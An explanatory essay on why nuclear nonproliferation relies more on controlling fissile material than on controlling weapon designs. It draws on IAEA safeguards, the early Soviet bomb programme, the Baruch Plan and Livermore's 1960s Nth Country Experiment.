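# Why nuclear security controls material rather than weapon designs

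## What a nuclear weapon needs and what can be controlled

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction. Atoms of uranium or plutonium split and release neutrons, which split more atoms, all within a tiny fraction of a second. Nine states have such weapons. Since the first test in 1945, governments have tried to keep that number small in two broad ways. **Knowledge control** limits who can learn or publish something, for example through classification or censorship. **Material control** limits who can make, hold or move a physical input. The international system relies mostly on material control, partly because the material is hard to make.

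### Fissile material and the two ways to make it

Every nuclear explosive needs **fissile material**, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a fast chain reaction. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, explains that this is true of both the simplest fission bomb and a modern thermonuclear weapon. Almost none of this material occurs in nature ready for use. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are versions of an element that differ in weight. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction, and about 0.7% is uranium-235, which can. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Anyone who wants a bomb therefore has to make the material or get it from someone who has made it.

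The uranium route is **enrichment**, which raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by their small difference in weight. Nearly all plants now use **gas centrifuges**, fast-spinning cylinders filled with a uranium gas. Each machine changes the proportions only slightly, so operators connect a great many of them. Most power reactors run on uranium with up to 5% uranium-235. Uranium with 20% or more is **highly enriched uranium** (HEU), and weapons-grade is about 90%.

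Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235. If none of the seven is lost, reaching 5% uranium-235 means removing about 860 of the other atoms. Reaching 20% means removing about 105 more, and going from there to 90% means removing only about 27 more. Counting atoms is a rough guide to the effort, but it explains why the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, treats stocks at 20% and 60% as a particular concern in *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

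To enrich uranium, a weapons programme needs an industrial plant with a supply of uranium gas, precision machinery and trained staff, but the plant can be tiny next to a commercial one. Engineers measure a plant's capacity in separative work units, which reflect the effort of separating isotopes. *World nuclear forces*, by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists Russia's civilian plant at Novouralsk at 13.3 million units a year. Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta has 30,000 to 45,000, at most about a third of one per cent of Novouralsk's capacity. This small size mattered a good deal once centrifuge technology began to spread.

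Plutonium for weapons is made in a reactor. Uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons, and each atom that captures one becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. The plutonium comes out mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste products, so a second plant has to separate it chemically, a step called **reprocessing**. That plant is big and expensive because workers have to run the chemistry from behind heavy shielding. Weapon designers prefer plutonium made for the purpose, but Friess and colleagues note that plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel is usable too. They also conclude that every state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce weapon material. This complicates efforts to keep civil and military programmes apart.

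### From material to weapon

A nuclear weapons programme needs a design as well as material. The design is a plan for bringing about the chain reaction. The programme also needs fabrication, in which workshops turn the uranium or plutonium into metal and shape the components. Finally, it needs a means of delivery, such as an aircraft or a missile, unless the device will be driven to its target.

Obtaining fissile material is "widely regarded as the most difficult task" in building a nuclear weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018), but it is not always the slowest. US officials estimated that under the 2015 nuclear deal Iran would need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, and about a year to design and fabricate the weapon, with both done at the same time. Iran then exceeded the deal's limits on centrifuges and on its uranium stock. By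 May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make the uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service. Official estimates for the remaining steps, from 2022 and 2023, ranged from several months to about a year. So once a state has enrichment plants and a large stock of uranium, design and fabrication take longer than making the weapons-grade material. Controlling material is most effective before a programme reaches that stage.

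### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses a planning figure called a **significant quantity**. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium. For HEU it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% or 125 kg enriched to 20%. For natural uranium it is 10 tonnes, which gives some idea of how much material an enrichment plant has to process.

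The IAEA uses these numbers to plan inspections. It tries to visit often enough, and measure well enough, to notice in time if one significant quantity leaves a site. How soon it needs to notice depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon components, which the agency estimates would take days for metal, weeks for most pure compounds, and months for plutonium still in spent fuel. It bases these estimates on pessimistic assumptions, including that the state has already built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. For HEU, the goal is detection within one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July.

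IAEA inspections aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is neither a critical mass nor the least that a weapon could contain. People often misread the figure. An Arms Control Association fact sheet, for example, presents 8 kg of plutonium as the IAEA's estimate of what suffices for one device. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argues that this kind of reading is wrong and hides the real risk that a state might divert less than a significant quantity and still have enough for a weapon. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions about the adversary, uses a smaller figure for plutonium. The IAEA's figure depends partly on budgets, because halving it would require inspecting about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for that.

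### Restricted Data

The United States has a special legal category for nuclear information, **Restricted Data**, which dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* it comprises "all data" on three subjects:

1. designing, making or using atomic weapons;
2. producing "special nuclear material", which is essentially plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. using that material to generate energy.

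The second head covers how to make special nuclear material, as well as how to use it. To "produce" the material includes refining it and separating it from other substances, so the law covers both centrifuge engineering and reprocessing chemistry. The third head extends to reactor engineering. Missiles are mostly excluded because the definition of an atomic weapon leaves out any separable means of delivery.

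The words "all data" apply no matter who produced the data. Under the U.S. Code, information leaves the category only when officials decide that publishing it would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret". On that reading, a physicist with no clearance and no government contract could create Restricted Data on her own. In 1979 the government sued a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

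So governments control knowledge as well as material, but Restricted Data is one country's law. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, treats information differently. Its members without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, while all members, as the IAEA summarises Article IV, undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses. The treaty does forbid the nuclear-weapon states to help others build a bomb, and handing over a design would surely count as help, but it requires inspectors to verify only where the material goes.

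### Safeguards, physical protection and export controls

**Safeguards** are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to check that a state has not diverted material. The state declares what it has, and inspectors count items, take samples and compare the results with the state's records. They look for falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the inspection. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. Safeguards cannot physically stop a government from taking its own material, but they make it more likely that other governments will find out early, and the IAEA relies on that risk to deter diversion.

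Safeguards apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers accept safeguards only on what they volunteer, and most of the world's fissile material is outside the system. In *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Only about a tenth of the total was under international safeguards or other outside monitoring. That tenth includes about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that American inspectors have probably stopped visiting.

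**Physical protection** uses guards, barriers, vaults and alarms to prevent theft. Safeguards address diversion by the government that owns the material. A country can do well at one and badly at the other, since a state with excellent vaults can still divert its own plutonium. Each state is responsible for protecting the material it holds. The IAEA publishes recommendations, and a 1980 convention, later amended, sets out common obligations. Warnings in the 1970s about theft did much to shape these rules.

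**Export controls** require companies to get permission before they ship sensitive goods abroad. In 1971 a group of NPT members, the Zangger Committee, began drawing up a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment and materials. Exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines date from 1978, keeps a similar list and adds dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Its lists include software and technology, so they control some knowledge as well as material. Each government applies the two groups' guidelines through its own laws, and centrifuges spread despite them.

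### Four questions

A government might keep a kilogram of plutonium and a page of design notes behind the same door. Whether it can go on controlling them depends on four things, and one can ask about them just as well for a centrifuge or a computer chip:

1. Can the thing be copied cheaply?
2. Is it hard to make?
3. Can it be seen and counted?
4. Can it be taken back once it has spread?

Plutonium can't be copied as a design can, because every kilogram takes reactor time, spent fuel and reprocessing, and few organisations have the plants. It is easy to track in a sealed, numbered container but much harder to track in a working reprocessing plant, where some of it sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement carries an error. A kilogram is only an eighth of a significant quantity, less than the loss that the IAEA sets out to detect. A patient state could remove a little at a time, so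 inspectors have to compare records with measured stocks over long periods to catch it.

Plutonium can be physically recovered because it is in one place at a time. Police can seize it from a thief, and a state can ship it home. The owner of highly enriched uranium (HEU) can also dilute it with uranium of lower enrichment, which only more enrichment can undo. Norway plans to do this with its remaining stock, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project. Plutonium is harder to make unusable this way, since a chemist can separate it again from any uranium mixed into it. Governments can also abandon plans to dispose of it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials records that the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025, and that Russia formally left the two countries' disposal agreement that October.

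Weapon design notes are harder to control than nuclear material in nearly every respect. Anyone with a camera can copy a page in a second, and the owner, who still has the original, may never notice. The first design was hard to produce, when nobody knew whether it would work, but later ones are easier, and a capable outsider may work out part of the design without seeing the notes. Officials can number the sheets and log who signs for them, but they cannot track what readers remember. After a leak, they can recall the document and prosecute whoever leaked it, but they cannot remove the knowledge from people who have read it.

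However, much of what a weapons laboratory can do depends on **tacit knowledge**, skill that people gain through practice and from each other and that documents do not convey. The Congressional Research Service notes that Iran may lack enough experience in producing uranium metal. More documents might not fill that gap. Because this kind of skill is slow to copy and hard to acquire, it resembles plutonium more than a written design. A government can monitor where its specialists work, though it cannot make them forget what they know.

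## The first Soviet bomb: a stolen design and a shortage of uranium

From 1945 to 1949 the United States tried to deny the Soviet Union both the design of the bomb and the material to make one. It kept the technical details secret, first under wartime rules and then by law, and together with Britain it tried to buy up the uranium ore that a rival would need. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. It copied the American plutonium design, which Soviet intelligence had held a detailed description of since June 1945. The Soviet Union spent most of the four years in between finding uranium and turning it into plutonium.

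### The Smyth Report and the 1946 Act

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a history of the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme. The book was written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth and is usually called the Smyth Report. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the project's senior scientific administrators, had proposed it in 1944 because they thought a democracy could not make decisions about atomic energy without some basic facts. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, supported it because about 500,000 people had worked on the bomb and many of them would soon want to talk about it. His foreword warned that the book contained everything they could discuss, and that anyone who disclosed more could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act. The historian Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, traces this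 approach to an earlier mistake, when Groves tried to ban all local news about the plutonium works at Hanford and reporters who got nothing from him found out a good deal on their own.

Groves and his advisers let Smyth include only information that was already known, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Smyth later recalled, in an article for the IAEA, that Groves's adviser Richard Tolman checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. Most of what survived was nuclear physics. A reader could learn what fission is, why a chain reaction grows and, in outline, how one might separate isotopes. Smyth had to cut the metallurgy, much of the chemistry, and the work on implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb. The report had only two paragraphs on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

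*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) reprints a letter in which Smyth explained some of these cuts. Groves wanted the metallurgy out because an average scientist would find such work extremely difficult without "supplies and material which would not be available to him". So Groves published what a good physicist could work out anywhere and held back what people had learned by handling plutonium. Historians disagree about how much of the book's slant towards physics comes from these rules. Rebecca Press Schwartz, who wrote the first serious study of the book, pointed to both the rules and Smyth's own tastes. Wellerstein thinks her readers have underrated the influence of Smyth's tastes, since physicists ran much of the project and naturally saw the bomb as theirs.

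Some officials objected that the book would help the Soviet Union, and the British disliked the idea of publishing it. President Truman approved publication on 9 August. Soviet scientists did use the book, according to Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the early British bomb effort and who reviewed David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books in 1995. But he also points out that they had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, which no government could keep secret after Hiroshima.

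Congress then wrote secrecy into peacetime law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A Senate committee added the bill's secrecy provision that April, creating the category of Restricted Data, as Wellerstein recounts in *Liminal 1946* (2013), on his blog Restricted Data. The House added FBI investigations of every employee with access and raised the maximum penalty for espionage to death, and both changes stayed in the final Act.

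The Act also kept the secrets from Britain, which had sent scientists to help build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had privately agreed in 1944 that their countries would go on collaborating fully after the war. But Truman told the British in April 1946 that he would share only basic science, and the Act then made it illegal to share more, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972). Britain lost access to American work a year after Moscow had received the design.

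### What Soviet intelligence obtained

The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published papers on nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. By 1941, drawing on a paper that Peierls had published openly in England, they had worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tonnes. In 1942 another physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin about it.

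By then Soviet intelligence had a British government report from 1941 which found that a bomb was feasible. It reached Moscow that October, almost certainly through the British official John Cairncross, but nobody acted on it for about a year. *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), recorded for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, attributes the delay to the German army's advance on Moscow and to the suspicion of Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, that the documents were a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom Stalin put in charge of a small research project, saw the report in late 1942 and took it very seriously. He could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. According to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let them do the work independently, and they credited him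 with remarkable intuition.

The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British team in 1944. Most scientists there knew only their own part of the work, but Max Perutz's *Klaus Fuchs*, in the London Review of Books, describes how Robert Oppenheimer, the director, brought Fuchs into discussions of all of it. Fuchs told the Soviets how plutonium behaves, which they could not measure because they had none. In June 1945 he gave them the detailed description of the bomb. Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, later told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work fast. Khariton's team still checked everything themselves because they could not be sure that Fuchs was reliable.

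Spies also passed on some material. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium. This was useful as a laboratory sample but millions of times too little for a weapon.

### The attempt to buy the world's uranium

Groves doubted that secrecy would be enough, so he also sought control of uranium ore. To locate deposits, the secret Murray Hill Area Project searched tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to the ore. To hide the purchases from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In 1945 the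 Trust secured exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. The Congo and Canada together supplied 86% of the Manhattan Project's own uranium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Grand Junction, CO*.

Groves reported the results in a secret letter of December 1945, which the State Department published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945). The Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium coming from the world's producing countries. But looking ten years ahead, Groves estimated that they held only 35% of the uranium in large low-grade deposits that someone might mine regardless of cost. The other 65% was in Russia and Argentina. He thought the Russian deposits would probably remain unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

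Less than two months later Stalin told Kurchatov to build the bomb "on a Russian scale" and to spare no expense. In August 1945 the Soviet government had not known where its uranium would come from. It had hardly prospected at home, the known deposits in Central Asia were undeveloped, and the old Czechoslovak mine at Jáchymov was small. In 1946 Soviet geologists found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working for the Soviet programme, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. About 200,000 were mining in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 more were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, where the mines in Central Asia used prisoners.

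The Americans had also tried to keep German uranium out of Soviet hands. At the end of the war, US troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory due to pass to the Soviet Union, but they could not remove the deposits. Groves arranged the bombing of the plant that made Germany's uranium metal. The plant's leading specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, and his research team then went to work for the Soviet programme. American intelligence learned this from intercepted letters, according to an account published by the CIA, but had little idea how much uranium the Soviet Union was producing.

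As late as 1948, Groves wrote in a magazine that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to match the Manhattan Project. But the CIA had already estimated in 1946 that a Soviet bomb was possible from 1950, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*.

### What set the date of the test

Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the programme would miss that date. The first problem was that Kurchatov had too little uranium for a reactor of the type Enrico Fermi had built in Chicago in 1942. In May 1945 Khariton and a colleague, searching defeated Germany, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Groves had assumed in his letter that an atomic energy project needed at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Khariton later said that Kurchatov reckoned the find saved a year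 on the experimental reactor, which started in December 1946.

The reactor built to make plutonium for weapons, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, started in June 1948, fourteen months before the test. Holloway recalled in the interview that problems had shut the production reactor down for a year. If the same reactor made the plutonium for the test, the stoppage was probably shorter, because a year's shutdown would have left little time to produce it by August 1949. The enrichment plants took longer and produced no HEU until 1951. According to Holloway, if HEU had come earlier, the Soviet Union would have tested a simpler uranium bomb first and left the copy of the American plutonium bomb for later. The supply of fissile material therefore determined which bomb the Soviet Union built first, as well as when.

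Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in a November 1950 interview that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists mentioned estimates of about two years for all the spies together. In Russia in the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind the bomb's success. The scientists were furious and published records of their own work. They agreed that intelligence had kept them from following false trails, but they still had many problems to solve.

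Dean had no access to Soviet records, and these estimates do not separate the bomb's design from the advice about how to make plutonium. Because the plutonium was late, finishing the design a year sooner would only have meant waiting a year longer for plutonium. Intelligence could bring the test forward only by speeding up the reactors and plants, for example if Kurchatov learned early on which routes had worked in America. It could plausibly have saved one or two years that way, but a saving that large is much less plausible for the stolen design alone. The uranium oxide from Neustadt, which a Soviet team found by searching defeated Germany, may have saved about as much time as the lower estimate for Fuchs.

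Secrecy and the control of ore had both failed within four years of Hiroshima. Secrecy failed even before the first test in New Mexico, because one well-placed physicist could pass on a design that had taken thousands of people to produce. The control of ore failed because ore is the most common form of the material, and the Trust's near-monopoly covered only the places where companies already found it worth mining. A large country that ignores the cost will probably find some, though few could have put 300,000 people to work on it, as the Soviet Union did. Enriched uranium, and the plutonium that reactors make from uranium, are much scarcer than ore. The United States had no means of controlling their production inside the Soviet Union, so the events of 1949 are poor evidence about whether such control would work.

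### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

American advisers had already proposed controlling every step from the mine onwards. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, took charge of a committee on the international control of atomic energy. It appointed a board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, with Oppenheimer as its physicist. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out the board's plan that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

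The board first considered the obvious idea of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. All five members concluded that this would fail as long as each country ran its own nuclear industry. Most of the steps toward a power station are also steps toward a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owner meant to do with its product. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to understand the technology as well as the people they were checking did, and the board doubted that anyone so able would want the job. It called an inspector's motive "pathetically inadequate" to the "immense and dreary task". Inspectors would also cause friction wherever they went, and each country, fearing that another was cheating, would be tempted to cheat first.

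The board proposed banning governments from dangerous nuclear activities, whatever their purpose. This was possible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, which limited what had to be controlled. The board called an activity dangerous if it went a long way towards solving one of three problems: getting the raw material, making enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning these into weapons. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, enrichment plants and large plutonium-producing reactors, and would do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep the rest, such as medical tracers and small research reactors. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light" even without proof of what the uranium was for.

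The board wanted to leave some power reactors in national hands because their fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with something that made it unsuitable for bombs. This later proved too optimistic, because denaturing works up to a point for enriched uranium but not for plutonium, which a chemist can separate out again. The board accepted, though, that the line between safe and dangerous would move and that the Authority would have to keep redrawing it.

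Barnard and colleagues also distinguished between the facilities and stockpiles in the American monopoly and the knowledge behind them. The United States could transfer the facilities and stockpiles to the Authority on a schedule, and would still have many of them if the plan broke down partway. But it would have to disclose some of the knowledge just to hold the negotiations. Acheson's committee, of which Groves was a member, thought these first disclosures might save as much as a year for a country that already had the industry, scientists and ore to make a bomb in five years. The board thought that even with all the theory, such a country would need many years of work.

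### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier with many friends in Congress, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it, including the international authority. His main change was to add enforcement, which the board had left out partly to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union. He insisted on "immediate and certain" penalties for violations, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in place.

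Baruch announced the proposal on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Only the United States had any bombs. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. The UN commission approved a report based largely on the American plan on 30 December, according to a dispatch that day by Peter Kihss (1946), in *1946*. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Some accounts give 31 December, the day the report went to the Security Council.) The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, and the plan got no further.

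The Soviet record suggests that the original plan would have failed even without Baruch's stand on the veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet position. A scientific adviser had warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all checks. By then Stalin's crash programme was more than a year old. Decades later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

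Wu is more critical of the American side, which she thinks relied too heavily on a technical scheme and paid too little attention to what the Soviet government wanted. When Holloway began his book, he shared the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's hope that early openness with Stalin could lead to cooperation. By the end he no longer believed this, though he still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb before using it. The UN talks dragged on until the delegates suspended them in November 1949, three months after the Soviet test.

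## The Nth Country Experiment, 1964–1967

Soviet scientists had a stolen American design to copy, but by the early 1960s American officials were worrying about countries that had no spy at Los Alamos. France had tested a bomb in 1960, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers in the 1970s. Analysts called this the "Nth country problem" because nobody knew how many countries would follow. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out whether a few young physicists with no weapons background could design a bomb from public sources alone.

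### The question and the rules

A country that wants a few nuclear weapons has two major technical problems, making the material and designing the weapon, according to Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*. James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who coordinated the experiment's technical side, limited it to the design. He later explained, in a briefing printed in Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, that the laboratory had set aside the production of material and ruled out engineering and fabrication. Under the written rules, the participants were to assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape". Their goal was a "credible" design with a "militarily significant yield". Nobody gave them a figure for the yield, and the rules specified only that a small number of the weapons should have a significant effect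 on a small nation's foreign relations.

Livermore first chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just finished their doctorates and agreed to work half-time. Robert Selden, an army officer who also had a new doctorate, joined full-time in March 1965. The laboratory wanted people who knew little about nuclear weapons. Selden had never heard of implosion. He had crammed nuclear physics for his interview and was surprised that the interviewer didn't seem to mind how little he knew. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had once seen an exhibit that modelled a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls.

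Still, Dobson and Selden knew more about nuclear physics than later retellings suggest. Dobson had written his thesis on the radioactive decay of a nucleus, and Selden had taken a semester of experimental nuclear physics from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Yet the summary of Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003), a magazine article based on interviews with both men, describes "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge".

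The three could read anything that wasn't classified. They worked inside the laboratory's fence but could discuss the substance of their work with its weapon designers only in writing, because Frank wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". A committee of senior staff stood in for the rest of the imaginary country's scientists. When the three wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they described it on paper, and the committee sent back a result that answered only what they had asked. Frank compared this to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

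These rules hindered the designers, who could not discuss their ideas with experienced colleagues and put off some requests for fear of looking foolish in front of senior staff. But they also got reliable answers from one of the best weapons laboratories in the world. The usual figure for the effort, three man-years, counts only the designers' own time. A real Nth country would also have had to find and pay people to do the experiments.

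### Three man-years of work

The designers began by reading. "You just go to the library and you start looking," Selden recalled in an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). They thought they had two advantages over the scientists at wartime Los Alamos. They could read twenty years of publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and they knew, as Soviet scientists had after Hiroshima, that a bomb could be built.

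Early on, the physicists had to choose between plutonium and highly enriched uranium. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury Department" told them that the two would cost about the same and that the country could produce only one. Uranium would have allowed the simpler kind of bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and they later wrote that they could have finished such a design much sooner. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb instead, partly because making plutonium would give the country reactor technology and partly because implosion seemed "a more sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing problem".

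F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, thought that this choice had more to do with the designers' tastes than with the needs of an Nth country. They wrote that a government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem, and would hardly ask its weapon scientists to plan the national economy. If they were right, a country that already has highly enriched uranium would need less than three man-years of design work, so keeping design information from it would achieve less.

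The designers later divided their progress into three phases. In the first, they reached the level of a report on the Nth country problem that three American scientists had published in 1960. In the second, they put numbers to the ideas, and by December 1965 they had a complete design. They thought they needed another month or two of calculation before submitting it. While doing the calculations, they learned how much they had not understood, and the third phase took all of 1966. They wrote that they would have submitted a design from the second phase if they had known how long the third would take.

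They submitted the final version in September 1966 and the full report in December. By then they had spent about three man-years of work over two and a half years, almost half of that work on the final report and other documentation. They believed the bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. They also guessed, from news reports of Chinese tests, that China might test a hydrogen bomb within about a year, which it did in 1967.

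On 10 April 1967 the laboratory "tested" the device on paper by telling the designers to assume that it had gone off and giving them results. The committee held a small party for the imaginary sixth nuclear power, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Dobson and Selden then briefed the US Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, the State Department and the other weapons laboratories. They spoke in the style of a television news programme with two presenters, and introduced themselves as representatives of the Nth country's own Atomic Energy Commission. Selden later joined Livermore's bomb designers, and Dobson left to teach physics.

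### What the plutonium would have cost

In an appendix to the 1967 report, C. R. Henry estimated what the country would have had to build, treating the reactor and its processing plants separately from the plant that would make the weapons.

| Task | People | Cost in 1960s dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the bomb | Three man-years in total | No estimate given |
| Making about 50 kg of plutonium a year | Several hundred staff | About $60 million to build, about $10 million a year to run |
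| Making the weapons | About 400 staff | Withheld by the Department of Energy |

Fifty kilograms is a little over six of the IAEA's significant quantities. Building the plutonium complex and running it for its first year of full production would have cost $70 million, or $1.4 million per kilogram. Over ten years, the complex would have cost $160 million and produced 500 kg, or $320,000 per kilogram. Even at $100,000 per man-year, far more than a young physicist earned at the time, the three man-years of design work would have cost $300,000, slightly less than one kilogram of plutonium at the ten-year price. The gap in labour is just as wide, because several hundred people do three man-years of work in less than a week.

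Henry's figures are rough. He worked partly from published reactor prices, including $40 million for a German reactor of the size he had in mind, excluding its fuel plants. He did not subtract income from selling the reactor's electricity. But even a fivefold error would leave the comparison much the same.

A bigger problem is that the three man-years cover only a design on paper. The weapons plant in Henry's appendix has about ten buildings and a staff of 400, which is of the same order as the plutonium complex's staff. Comparing three man-years with $60 million leaves out these people and makes all of weapon-making look almost free. Even so, Henry expected the weapons plant to run only one shift a day, because it would usually be waiting for plutonium.

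Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) states the usual conclusion from the experiment, that countries are limited by access to fissile material rather than by scientific know-how. The experiment could not have shown this by itself. It assumed the material was available, so it could not compare the difficulty of obtaining it with the difficulty of design. It also left out fabrication, which requires much of the know-how. Henry's estimate and the Soviet programme, which had a design in 1945 but had to wait for plutonium, support the conclusion better.

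### Would the bomb have worked?

The best-known evidence is a remark by Frank, who told Dobson and Selden after their last briefing, at Livermore, that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson repeated this to journalists more than thirty years later, and the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, quotes it. In that account, the two men had not known until then whether the design would work. But according to reports written at the time, the laboratory gave them test results in April 1967. Perhaps they received only measurements, without being told whether the design would work, but the reports are too heavily censored to tell.

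In the few uncensored lines of their review, however, Eby and Germain wrote that Livermore's calculations disagreed with two of the designers' numbers, and that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Building on these lines, the historian Wellerstein (2012) pointed out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that nothing in the 1967 report suggests that anyone except the three physicists expected the bomb to work as planned. Dobson's story was the only evidence of success, and "the same order of magnitude" could cover almost anything from a small explosion to a very large one. Wellerstein's hunch was that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most. In his view, the hardest part of designing a bomb is knowing that it will work, and the United States and the Soviet Union got that confidence from thousands of test explosions. Critics made a similar objection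 to the bomb designs that American students drew up in the 1970s.

In January 2025 the National Security Archive published new evidence, including the 1969 report by Dobson and colleagues, with most of its pages blank, and a State Department notice of a forthcoming briefing. The notice said that the three had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". In the 1969 report, Frank tells his audience the two facts about the experiment that are not secret: Livermore used only unclassified sources, and the experiment was successful.

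So Wellerstein's statement that there was no evidence of success no longer holds. The experiment's coordinator called it a success at the time, in front of people with the clearances to question him. In the passages now public, he did not say how large the explosion would have been. His verdict is compatible with the review, because Eby and Germain objected to the designers' confidence in a particular yield, and a bomb can miss its predicted yield and still destroy a city. The design probably would have exploded with considerable force, but the designers could not have known how much.

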